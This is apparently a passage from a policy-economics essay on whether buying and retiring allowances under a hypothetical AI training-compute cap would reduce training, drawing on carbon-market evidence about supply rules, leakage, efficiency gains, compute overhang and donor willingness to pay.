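Until the rules change, a donor can get the same result by holding an allowance for a while before cancelling it. The supplement to *Climate-conscious consumers and the buy, bank, burn program* (Gerlagh and Heijmans, 2019) compares this with cancelling the allowance at once. A held allowance still counts as being in circulation, so the EU continues to withhold allowances because of it.

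Their simplest model has two periods, so it applies to the two-lab market if that market runs for two years. For each allowance the labs bank in the first year, the regulator issues 0.8 fewer in the second. Because the labs can use an allowance in whichever year it is worth more, the price is the same in both years (ignoring interest), and any price increase cuts use equally in each.

Suppose an outsider buys 10 allowances in the first year and cancels them immediately. The labs mostly cope by banking 8.3 fewer allowances that year. The regulator responds by issuing 6.7 more in the second year. Over the two years, total use falls by only 3.3 units.

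Now suppose the outsider announces that it will hold the 10 allowances until the second year and then cancel them. The labs know allowances will be scarce, so they use 8.3 fewer units in the first year. The number of unused allowances, including the outsider's, rises by 8.3, and the regulator issues 6.7 fewer in the second year. Total use falls by 16.7 units, which is the 10 the outsider cancelled plus the 6.7 the regulator never issued.

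| | Change in use, year 1 | Change in use, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply, cancelled in either year | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Supply depends on the bank, cancelled at once | −1.7 | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| Supply depends on the bank, held and then cancelled | −8.3 | −8.3 | −16.7 |

The reduction per allowance is a third of a unit if the holder cancels it at once and five-thirds if the holder waits. *Manipulation of the carbon emissions system threatens climate targets*, a 2019 press release from Tilburg University, gives two-fifths for cancelling at once and the same five-thirds for waiting. If the regulator issued one allowance fewer for each one banked, as the EU now does in the middle range, the formulas would give zero for cancelling at once and two for waiting.

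The outsider pays for one tonne, and the regulated firms pay for the extra two-thirds because they have to make do with fewer allowances. The press release criticizes this for letting climate-conscious consumers "be virtuous at the cost of others". Someone who thinks the cap is too loose may not mind, but in a compute market the labs would certainly notice that they had fewer allowances.

The extra reduction also depends on whether the labs believe the outsider will cancel its allowances. If they expected it to sell the 10 allowances in the second year, they would have no reason to use less in the first, and the eventual cancellation would reduce use by only 10 units. A charity that wanted the larger effect would have to commit publicly to cancelling, perhaps by putting the allowances in a trust that could only cancel them. Even then, the government might change the supply rule or make old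 allowances expire before the cancellation date.

Gerlagh and Heijmans suggest waiting to retire allowances until the EU stops adding to the reserve, which happens when fewer than 833 million allowances are in circulation. *Voluntary offsetting credits and allowances* (2020), a report for the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), gives similar advice to people who buy allowances to offset their own emissions. By CE Delft's estimate, someone who bought allowances today would have to wait until about 2030 to retire them.

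Announcing voluntary restraint in advance can also raise total use. Suppose lab B announces in the first year that it will train 10 fewer units in the second. The labs expect allowances to be cheaper later, so they bank less and use 8.3 more units in the first year. The regulator sees the smaller bank and issues 6.7 more allowances, so total use over the two years rises by 6.7 units. Gerlagh and colleagues call this a green paradox. It arises only because the supply of allowances depends on the bank, and under a fixed cap the promise would have had no effect on total use.

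*The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System* (van Thuyne, 2026) explains that in July 2026 the Commission proposed halving the rate at which the reserve takes in allowances, from 24% to 12%. At 12%, the reserve would take in 54% of any extra banked allowances over six years, instead of 81%. Cancelling immediately would therefore be more effective than at 24%, and waiting to cancel would gain less.

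### When politicians change the cap

A cap stays fixed only until the government sets the next one. The July proposal would also slow the yearly reduction in the EU's cap from 4.4% to 3.7% after 2030 and to 1.7% after 2035. If good international credits were unavailable, the reduction after 2035 would be 2.7%. The supply of new allowances would continue into the 2040s, rather than approaching zero around 2039 as it would under the present rules.

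Retirement didn't cause any of this, because private owners had cancelled far too few allowances to affect the disputed price of €78.58. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) describes pressure from industry and from countries including Italy and Poland, which argue that the market makes Europe less competitive. Spain warned that weakening it would punish companies that had cut their emissions early.

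But the episode shows how a government might react if retirement did raise the price. In the two-lab market, retiring a tenth of the allowances raises the price of the rest by 17%. The labs would tell the government that activists were holding back the industry and ask for a bigger cap. If the government added back half of the retired allowances the next year, the lasting reduction would be 5 units instead of 10. If it added back all of them, the outsider would only have delayed 10 units of training by a year, which might still be useful to someone who mainly wants more time to prepare for dangerous AI.

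Governments can also hand out more allowances without changing the cap. In November 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million free allowances. According to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 28 million of these were left over because some plants hadn't met the conditions for receiving them. That is almost 38 times as many as private owners have ever cancelled. Persuading a regulator not to issue an allowance is less secure than buying one and having it cancelled, because the regulator can later decide to issue it after all.

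The government's reaction can also add to the effect of retiring allowances. If it sets each year's cap at 90% of the previous year's use, for example, cutting use from 100 to 90 lowers the next cap from 90 to 81. But low prices have often led regulators to tighten a market, as they did in Surat, RGGI and the EU. Retiring allowances from a loose market could keep the price just high enough for the government to carry on without tightening the cap.

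*How to Regulate Carbon Emissions with Climate-Conscious Consumers*, a theoretical paper by Herweg and Schmidt, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model of how regulation affects moral behaviour, consumers who buy and delete emission rights end up causing more emissions. Deleting a right can't raise emissions under a cap that is fixed and covers all emissions, so the result is a reason to worry about retirement when one of those conditions fails, not to expect it to backfire in general.

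In a compute scheme, a law could probably do less about political resetting than about any of the other conditions. Even if the law forbade the regulator to replace cancelled allowances, a later government could set a cap of 220 units instead of 200 because somebody had retired 20, and almost nobody could prove that this was the reason. Small retirements would be safer than large ones because they would give the labs less to complain about.

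### A checklist for a compute scheme

A buyer could check the law and the market data for the following before paying to retire a compute allowance. A legislature that wanted retirement to reduce compute use could use the same list when drafting the law.

- **Scarcity.** The price should be above any minimum, and the regulator should have no unsold allowances. The buyer should also ask how many allowances labs have banked and how many expire unused each year. A price based mostly on fears about a future cap calls for a discount.
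- **Extra supply.** The law should say how many allowances the regulator may add and at what price. It could also remove one allowance from the reserve for each one that somebody retires, which would prevent the regulator from replacing them.
- **The bank.** If supply depends on how many allowances people have saved, the regulator should count cancelled ones as still in circulation. Otherwise the buyer should consider holding allowances first, if they last long enough. With a two-year life there would be little time to wait.
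- **Allocation.** The total must not grow with the compute that labs use, the models they release or the revenue they earn.
- **Credits and fines.** There should be no offsets, or a limit that labs would reach anyway. A lab that pays a fine should still owe the missing allowances.
- **Later caps.** The government should have set the cap for at least as long as the labs could have kept the allowance. The regulator should publish retirements separately from unused allowances, so that nobody mistakes them for a lack of demand when choosing the next cap.

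## Would the training happen anyway, outside the cap or with less compute?

A cap limits only the training it covers. If an outsider retires 10 allowances and the covered labs train less, a foreign lab or a small domestic company may respond by training more. Economists call this leakage. The leakage rate, L, is the rise in use outside the cap divided by the fall inside it, so

fall in total use = fall under the cap × (1 − L)

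In the two-lab market with a fixed cap, retiring 10 allowances cuts the labs' use by 10 units. If developers elsewhere then use 4 more units, L is 0.4 and total use falls by 6. If the regulator replaces half of the retired allowances and L stays the same, use under the cap falls by only 5 units and total use by 3.

If the rate L is above 1, retiring allowances increases total training compute. Suppose customers switch to a foreign developer with worse methods that needs 12 units of compute to train a model the covered labs could have trained with 10. L is then 1.2, and the world uses 2 more units than it would have without the retirement.

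The leakage rate can also jump as allowances get more expensive. Suppose either lab could move training abroad, beyond the regulator's reach, for an extra $34 million a unit. When allowances cost $30 million, neither lab does so. Retiring eight allowances raises the price to $34 million and cuts total training by eight units. Retiring two more doesn't reduce the total, because the labs move two units abroad instead of paying a higher price. So a buyer needs to know how much leakage the last few retirements cause, which may be much more than the average for the whole scheme.

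### What carbon markets have measured

RGGI covers only power stations in its member states, but homes there can also use electricity from plants across the border. The states' original 2005 agreement called for regular monitoring of whether generation was shifting to plants outside the scheme, according to RGGI's *2017 Elec Monitoring Report*.

Some power generation did shift out of the RGGI states. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that coal-fired generation fell in those states while gas-fired generation rose in the surrounding regions. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022) reports that these results imply a leakage rate of about 50% and lower total emissions. An earlier version of the 2018 paper, *Beneficial Leakage* (Fell and Maniloff, 2015), estimated that only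 a quarter of the apparent cuts had leaked. It also found that the plants outside RGGI were cleaner than those inside, so the shift itself slightly reduced total emissions.

California tried to prevent leakage by making importers surrender allowances for the electricity they bring into the state. But a utility in a neighbouring state that owns a dam and a coal plant can sell the dam's output to California and burn the coal for its customers at home. California's imports then look cleaner, although the same plants are running as before.

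Lo Prete and colleagues simulated the western electricity market and estimated leakage rates of 96% for 2013 and 83% for 2016. They also compared western power plants with similar plants elsewhere in the US, which was consistent with rates from 41% to 218% for 2013 and from 17% to 177% for 2016. These ranges are too wide to settle how much California's carbon market cut emissions from electricity, but they show that leakage above 100% is possible in practice.

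A trained model crosses borders even more easily than electricity, because it is a file. But leakage also requires spare capacity outside the cap. Gas plants near the RGGI states were able to run for more hours, whereas Chinese AI labs, the most obvious candidates to expand if US labs cut back, are short of chips.

### Could Chinese labs make up the difference?

The US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Suppose that, without a cap, US labs would train with 160 units of compute and Chinese labs with 10. A US cap of 100 units would remove 60. Even if Chinese labs doubled their training in response, they would add only 10 units, a leakage rate of 17%.

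Doubling would be hard. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. The US has just made renting much harder, and Nvidia has introduced technology to track where its chips are. Tencent's president has admitted that the company's model training will slow.

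China is trying to make its own chips, but the Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of one Chinese company's output of advanced AI memory is usable. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI expects the gap between US and Chinese AI to narrow little over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding China's chip production. It is much less sure about later years. Leakage to China would therefore probably start low and rise over time.

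A US cap would depend on those export controls. If the cap led American labs to buy fewer chips, chipmakers would look for other customers, and without the controls some of the chips would be used to train models in China.

Most people who raise China as an objection are less worried about total FLOP than about China taking the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese labs were about 6–7 months behind American ones, and would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American labs have already tested, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old.

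The analysis also cites an estimate that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself give a lead of about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, each adds about three months. Cutting US training from 160 units to 100 would then shorten American labs' lead by about two months.

A cap that tightened every year relative to demand would erode the US lead further. If the cap started at today's level of use and doubled each year while American demand quadrupled, US labs would give up one doubling of compute a year. If Chinese compute grew as fast as American demand, a seven-month lead would last a little over two years. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American labs' inputs would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

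Drafting should also make the lead last longer than this calculation suggests. If American labs make fewer advances, Chinese labs have less to copy, so they slow down too. If Chinese labs used as much compute as before but got less out of it, leakage measured in FLOP would be zero, but their capabilities would still be lower than they would have been. If they also delayed training runs until they could see what worked in the US, leakage would be negative. At a leakage rate of −0.1, retiring 10 allowances would cut total training by 11 units.

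American labs are trying to stop others from training on their models' outputs, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data taken by 90–99%. If the safeguards keep working, the American lead should grow. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so a US slowdown would slow China less.

The American lead could also be less secure than it looks. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese lab Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI warns that models trained on another model's outputs may do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the gap may have been larger than the benchmark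 scores suggest.

Even a safe lead may not satisfy politicians. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A government that always wants a bigger lead might loosen the cap whenever a good Chinese model came out, undoing the effect of allowances retired earlier.

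### American labs training abroad

American labs could also move their own training to other countries. The law could address this by requiring allowances for all of a company's training, wherever its data centres are. It could also require allowances from foreign developers that sell models in the US, much as California does for imported electricity.

Both rules have gaps. A foreign developer could sell Americans a small model that needed few allowances and offer its largest one everywhere else, much as a utility can send its hydropower to California and its dirtier power elsewhere. Many Chinese labs also release open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run, so when an American company uses one, there may be no seller for the regulator to charge.

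### Small runs, hidden runs and inference

Some training could escape the cap without moving abroad. Companies below the scheme's threshold wouldn't need allowances, and a small company could download an open-weight model and improve it with its own compute. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI.

Better methods would make it easier every year to train a capable model below the cap's threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now will take 10²⁵ next year. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but would then have to supervise many more companies.

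A developer might also fail to report some of its training, or spread it over enough places that no single site stood out. This becomes more tempting as the price of allowances rises. Allowances added about 26% to the chip costs of Fernhill, the imaginary developer. If hiding the work used 26% more chip time, Fernhill would save nothing even if it never got caught. If allowances cost as much as the chips, hiding the work would save money unless it at least doubled the chip time.

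Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much hardware can evade controls. If smuggled chips provide a fifth of China's compute and China has a sixteenth as much compute as the US, they amount to a little over 1% of the American total. The same share of the two-lab market would be about 2 units out of 160. An American lab would find it harder to hide chips from annual audits than a smuggler does to get them over a border, but the lab would only have to hide what it used the chips for, not the chips themselves.

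The largest shift might be to inference. If a lab had more chips than its allowances let it use for training, it would probably use the spare chips to serve customers. This isn't leakage if the goal is to limit training, but retiring allowances would then do very little to reduce total AI computing.

Inference can also replace training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which takes more inference but can give better answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the training compute to reach the same performance on two science and mathematics benchmarks. A cap on training would encourage labs to use more inference instead.

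Labs also use inference for research, which creates a loophole even in the broad rule that exempts only serving customers and running safety evaluations. Two labs could become each other's customers, each running its models to write code and design experiments for the other. felipecalerof suggests counting AI services that a company buys from others if their outputs help its research, which would close the loophole.

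How much a cap leaked at home would depend heavily on its scope. A cap on pretraining alone would leak badly, because companies could shift compute to later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on those later stages for a smaller model. If a broad cap followed American companies abroad and export controls were in place, a leakage rate below RGGI's 50% seems plausible for the first few years, but this is a guess because nobody has measured it.

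### How long would a fixed cap hold capability down?

Even a cap with no leakage would limit only the number of operations. Better algorithms and data let labs reach the same capability with less compute, so models would keep improving under a fixed cap. Researchers often combine the two as

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If methods become 10 times as efficient, a lab can do with 10 units what used to take 100.

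Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. Gundlach estimates 1.6 times a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with data and model size held constant. Eli guesses 6.3 times in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The estimates differ partly because labs rarely publish how much compute they used.

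If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the cap is fixed, a lab with 10% less compute reaches any given capability later by

ln(1/0.9) / ln g years

At Epoch AI's best guess of 10, if an outsider retired a tenth of the allowances every year and every lab cut its training by a tenth, models would arrive 17 days later than under the cap alone. If the cap doubled each year instead of staying fixed, the delay would be 13 days.

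The cap itself slows progress much more. Suppose training compute would have kept growing fourfold a year without a cap, and the government freezes it at today's level. (Spending on compute is still growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.) Effective compute then grows by a factor of g each year instead of 4g. The last column of the table shows how long three years' worth of uncapped progress would take under the cap.

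| Efficiency gain per year | Delay from retiring 10% | Time to make three years' progress under a frozen cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 82 days | 11.8 years |
| 2× (Epoch AI, low end) | 55 days | 9 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI, best guess) | 17 days | 4.8 years |
| 50× (Epoch AI, high end) | 10 days | 4.1 years |

The 17-day delay can also be expressed as a difference in capability between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the assumptions in the table's third row, 10% less compute would lower capability by about 0.016 units, or about 3% of that gap.

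A frozen cap might also slow efficiency gains, because some improvements save more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small models with old and new designs. Switching from the older LSTM design to the modern transformer used in today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, the study estimated a combined gain of more than 3,000-fold from all the improvements it considered.

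Much of what looked like steady progress from new ideas may therefore have come from using a few old ones at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the measured improvement would have been much smaller if compute hadn't grown. If that is right, improvement under a fixed cap would be slower than the past rates of 10 times or more, and the cap would hold capability down for longer.

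This rests mainly on one study, which used experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to draw conclusions about runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A fixed cap wouldn't stop labs from improving their data, so it would be unwise to count on the first two rows of the table.

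MIRI's higher figure matters more for labs that are behind. They can train on a leading model's outputs, which saves a lot of compute but doesn't let them surpass that model. A cap could therefore delay the most capable new models by years while other developers catch up with existing ones in months.

### Cheaper models are a different matter

The price of using AI is also falling fast, but this is different from training efficiency. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after a score is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold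 a year two years later.

These figures measure what customers pay to run a finished model, so they also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tried to separate the causes, found that prices fell 5–10-fold a year, of which better algorithms accounted for about threefold. Putting 13 into the formula for training would be a mistake, because a price war can make AI cheaper to use without reducing the compute needed to train it.

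A training cap delays the first model with a given capability, but does little to keep that capability expensive once the model exists. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. If the danger comes from many people being able to use a capability, the cap's main benefit is the delay before anyone has it.

### Does scarcity make labs more efficient?

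Bornstein and Bedi's main example of scarcity leading to efficiency is DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and speculates that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 nearly matched, took ten times as much. A lab with few chips has more reason to gamble on an untested method that might save a lot of compute. If scarcity does work this way, a cap would push labs to find more efficient methods, which would partly offset its effect.

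DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it seems that labs under a cap would do the same training with less compute. OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, and several other labs built their own within months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* treats DeepSeek's savings as part of an existing trend of models becoming about three times cheaper to develop each year. DeepSeek did invent useful techniques, but a lab that started later would have needed less compute anyway.

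A shortage of compute also makes research harder. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, partly because some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. Epoch AI observes that scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern transformer-based language model all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Labs with less may have to use it more carefully, but that doesn't mean they find better methods faster.

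The effect of a cap probably depends on what it covers. If it covers only final training runs, a lab can use its spare chips for experiments, and every efficiency gain lets it get more out of its limited allowances, so efficiency could well improve faster than before the cap. If experiments need allowances too, the lab has the same incentive to save compute but fewer chances to learn how. felipecalerof therefore prefers to limit all research compute and calls this the closest thing to a speed brake.

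The extra incentive may not be very large in either case. Labs already spend billions of dollars on compute, so they want to use less of it whether or not they need allowances. At Fernhill's prices, a method that halves the compute for a run saves only about a quarter more money with the scheme than without it. For a broad cap at prices like these, the loss of experiments seems likely to matter more than the added incentive. If so, retiring allowances would slightly slow efficiency research as well as training, and the delays in the table would be slightly too short.

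### What happens when the cap ends?

While a cap holds back training, an overhang of better chips and methods builds up, and labs can use all of it at once when the cap ends. felipecalerof argues that a short pause may therefore gain very little time, and could make progress faster when people most need it to be slow.

Suppose a government freezes training compute for three years and then removes the cap. If demand would have grown fourfold a year, labs now want 64 times as much compute as the cap allowed, and they can start runs of that size at once if enough chips exist. In the earlier example, compute normally grows fourfold a year and efficiency tenfold, so a 64-fold jump in compute is worth about 13 months of progress at that pace. Labs could make much of that progress in the few months it takes to train a large model. Methods that work best at large scale would add to it, although labs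 would need time to identify them.

In reply, felipecalerof argues that a long cap should also slow chip progress. Chipmakers improve by making many chips, so the technology advances more slowly if they sell fewer. If the available compute had only doubled each year, the jump would be eightfold, or about seven months' worth of progress. The industry is already short of chips, so demand could fall a long way before any factory cut production.

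This reply is weaker for a cap on training alone. Labs could still buy as many chips as they needed to serve customers, so chipmakers would have nearly as much reason to expand and improve. When the cap ended, labs could immediately move many of those chips to training. A cap on all AI computing would create a smaller overhang, but it would also restrict a much larger amount of useful work.

An overhang also makes the cap harder to enforce while it lasts. As chips and methods improve, more countries and companies could afford a run that breaks the rules, and a lab that cheated could get further ahead. The leakage rate would therefore probably rise even if the cap never changed. Letting the cap rise each year would reduce this problem somewhat, but it would also allow more training.

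Retirement would make this problem only slightly worse, since retiring a tenth of the allowances each year would add about 10 days of progress to the jump at the end. But if the labs catch up when the cap ends, retirement will only have delayed their most capable models. A buyer who wants a more lasting effect has to hope that people use the extra days well, or that the government keeps some limit in place.

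## Who would pay to retire compute allowances, and would it be worth it?

No market for compute allowances exists, so their price has to be estimated. The cost of the compute an allowance covers is a reasonable starting point. An H100 running at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size Bornstein and Bedi give for training a state-of-the-art model, costs about $1.4 billion. If allowances cost as much as the compute they cover, retiring enough for 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million.

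Posted rental prices vary widely around $2 an hour. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median of $1.60 in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, cites a market median near $3.39. Amazon charges $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The same run would cost $1.1 billion at the lowest price and $4.1 billion at the highest. Labs that rent in bulk for years probably pay closer to the low end.

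Newer chips don't change the answer much. Sarı's median price for the latest generation is $5.45 an hour, but Nvidia's B200, one of those chips, is a little over twice as fast as an H100. The run would cost about $1.7 billion on B200s at that price.

### What $100 million a year would buy

The allowance price could be far above or below the cost of the compute, depending on how tight the cap is. Suppose five labs each have a million H100s and use a fifth of them for training and research. Together they use about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year for this work, which costs $17.5 billion at $2 per H100-hour.

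Suppose a donor has $100 million a year to spend, enough to be one of the larger funders of AI safety work. The table shows what that would buy, ignoring leakage, extra supply and the effect of the purchases on the price. The last column assumes a frozen cap and methods that become ten times as efficient each year.

| Allowance price compared with the compute it covers | Cost of retiring 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of the cap $100 million retires | Delay to new models |
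|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | $14 million | 5.7% | 9 days |
| The same | $139 million | 0.6% | 22 hours |
| Three times | $417 million | 0.2% | 7 hours |

The donor would have to spend this every year to keep models that far behind schedule. If demand grew while the cap stayed the same, the allowance price would probably rise. The labs' side has far more money. According to the AI policy publication Transformer, about $800 billion of contracts go to data centres each year, 8,000 times the donor's budget.

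In the middle row, a day's delay costs about $110 million a year. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the delay prevents. For carbon, there is an official estimate of the harm. Del Villar compares the $20 price of an RGGI allowance in 2025 with the EPA's estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $230 of damage. Each dollar spent retiring allowances therefore prevents about $12 of damage, or $5 if 60% of the reduction is offset by higher emissions elsewhere.

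Training compute has no such figure. As a rough test, suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, about a year of world output, and an extra year of preparation would make it one percentage point less likely. Each day of delay would then be worth $2.7 billion, about 25 times what it costs. But if the delayed models would have raised world output by 1%, each day of delay would also lose $2.7 billion in output, which cancels the benefit.

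Del Villar argues that the allowance price already measures what society gives up, since polluters would have paid more if the last tonne had been worth more. This is less convincing for AI, because a developer can't charge for much of the value that customers and other researchers get from its model. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone would put the harm far above $100 trillion and could easily find retiring allowances worthwhile, though someone who expects smaller accidents probably wouldn't.

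### Why the next allowance costs more

Large purchases cost more than the table implies. In the two-lab market, each retired allowance raises the price by $0.5 million, because the labs must give up a slightly more valuable unit of training. If the outsider pays the final market price for every allowance, retiring 10 costs $350 million, retiring 20 costs $800 million and retiring 40 costs $2 billion. The second 20 therefore cost 50% more than the first 20.

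If the labs are so reluctant to cut back that retiring 10 allowances pushes the price to $50 million each, buying them costs $500 million. Spreading purchases over several years is cheaper. In the original example, buying 10 allowances a year for two years costs $700 million, compared with $800 million for 20 at once.

### Renting chips and leaving them idle

Without a cap, someone who wanted less AI training could rent chips and leave them idle. Withholding 10²⁶ FLOP this way would take about 7,900 H100s for a year and cost $139 million, the same as retiring allowances in the table's middle row.

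This might displace some training for a few months, because chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to trying to buy drugs. The investor Tunguz reported that the rental price of a B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in spring 2026.

But unlike a regulator with a fixed cap, suppliers respond to high prices by building more. If supply responds to price three times as strongly as demand does, suppliers eventually replace three-quarters of the idle chips. The donor's rent might help pay for the replacements, since the smaller cloud companies borrow against future rental income to build data centres, as Transformer explains.

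Several exchanges also plan to offer futures on the price of compute. Buying these wouldn't take any chips out of use, because traders settle them in cash instead of taking delivery of chips.

### What people have paid to cancel a tonne

The best evidence on whether people would pay to retire allowances comes from experiments in which Germans could have real EU allowances cancelled. Löschel, Sturm and Vogt (2013), in *The demand for climate protection*, sold allowances to residents of Mannheim and then withdrew those allowances from the market. An earlier version of the paper (2010) describes the method. Each of the 202 participants received €40, read about climate change and the carbon market, and chose how many allowances to buy at each of five prices. The researchers then picked one price at random and carried out the purchases chosen at that price, so nobody could gain by giving a false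 answer.

On average, participants were willing to pay about €12 a tonne, but the median was zero. They bought more when they knew in advance that they could get a certificate. Younger people, better-educated people and Green Party voters also bought more.

Diederich and Goeschl ran a larger experiment, first described in *Willingness to Pay for Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions* (2011) and later published as *Willingness to Pay for Voluntary Climate Action and Its Determinants* (2014). They asked 2,440 German internet users of voting age to choose between a cash prize and having one allowance cancelled. The computer set each person's prize at random between €2 and €100, and one participant in 50 received what they had chosen.

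People were willing to pay €6.30 on average for an allowance, which cost about €15. Around 70% wouldn't pay anything, while a minority would pay a lot. A charity that retires allowances would probably do better seeking a few committed donors than appealing to the general public.

Even these results may be too optimistic, because the participants were giving up a windfall and the researchers handled the purchase for them. If one in ten of Germany's roughly 70 million adults had cancelled a single allowance, they would have cancelled more than nine times as many as all private holders in the EU did in 13 years.

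People may also care little about how much their money achieves. *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation* (Rodemeier, 2023) reports an experiment with 255,000 customers of a delivery service that sold carbon offsets. Customers bought more offsets when the price fell, but no more when each offset prevented more emissions. If donors to a compute charity behaved the same way, the charity would raise as much money in a market where half the reduction leaked as in one with no leakage.

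Good advice could help with this. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and colleagues used the cancellation of EU allowances to test how much people need to know before they will follow such advice (*General public takes up counterintuitive expert advice on effective climate action*, 2025). That matters when the best strategy is counterintuitive, such as buying an allowance now and cancelling it years later.

Demand might also jump after an accident. *Did Fukushima matter?* compares two of the German experiments and finds significantly higher demand for cancelled allowances in the one run after the 2011 nuclear disaster. If the public reacted to an AI disaster in the same way, donations would be highest when the government was most likely to tighten the cap.

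### Why the people who benefit don't pay

Suppose the last unit of training in the two-lab market does $50 of harm to each of a million people. Together they lose $50 million, so they would be better off as a group if they bought the allowance for $30 million and retired it. But each person would rather let the others pay, because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. Economists call this free-riding. A charity could reduce it by collecting pledges and charging people only if the total was enough to buy the allowance.

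*Revealed Preferences for Climate Protection when the Purely Individual Perspective is Relaxed* (Löschel, Sturm and Uehleke, 2013) found that people who bought more allowances also tended to expect others to buy more. But information about what others had done didn't change demand. When people couldn't act collectively, their expectations of others were consistent with free-riding.

Smith (2004), in *Two-Sided Emissions Allowance Markets and the Self-Correction Criterion*, explains what should happen when both polluters and the people they harm can buy allowances. Suppose every unit of training does $50 million of harm. The labs value their 60th unit at $50 million, so 60 units is the ideal total. If the regulator issues 100 allowances and outsiders are willing to pay for the full harm, they will retire 40. If it issues 50, the price will be $55 million, which is more than the harm from a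 unit, so outsiders won't buy any.

Because outsiders can free-ride on each other's purchases, they will pay less than the full harm to retire an allowance. If they will pay at most $35 million per allowance, they will retire only 10, leaving 90 units of training. Smith argues that this is still an improvement, because each retired allowance would have permitted training that did more harm than it was worth to the labs. The regulator can also infer from the retirements that the cap is too loose.

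Outsiders can correct a cap only when it is too loose, because they can retire allowances but can't issue them. A regulator that could rely on them to pay the full value of avoiding the harm might therefore issue more allowances than its best estimate of the right number. Smith and Yates (2003), in *Optimal pollution permit endowments in markets with endogenous emissions*, work out how many permits to issue when the regulator is unsure how much harm emissions cause and how severe free-riding is. In their model, a regulator that can learn over time issues more permits at first.

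Relying on people to buy and retire allowances looks risky for compute. A lack of buyers might mean that the cap is tight enough, or only that nobody has organised the people harmed by AI training to buy allowances. By the time the regulator knew which, the labs would already have trained their models. The regulator should therefore set the cap as if nobody will retire any allowances, unless donors have already committed the money.

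Asproudis and Weyman-Jones (2011), in *Third parties participation in tradable permits market. Do we need them?*, are more hopeful about organised groups. They compare environmental groups' income with permit prices in the EU market's oversupplied first phase, and conclude that the groups could have bought up the surplus. That may be true at the prices of the time, but buying so many permits would have raised the price.

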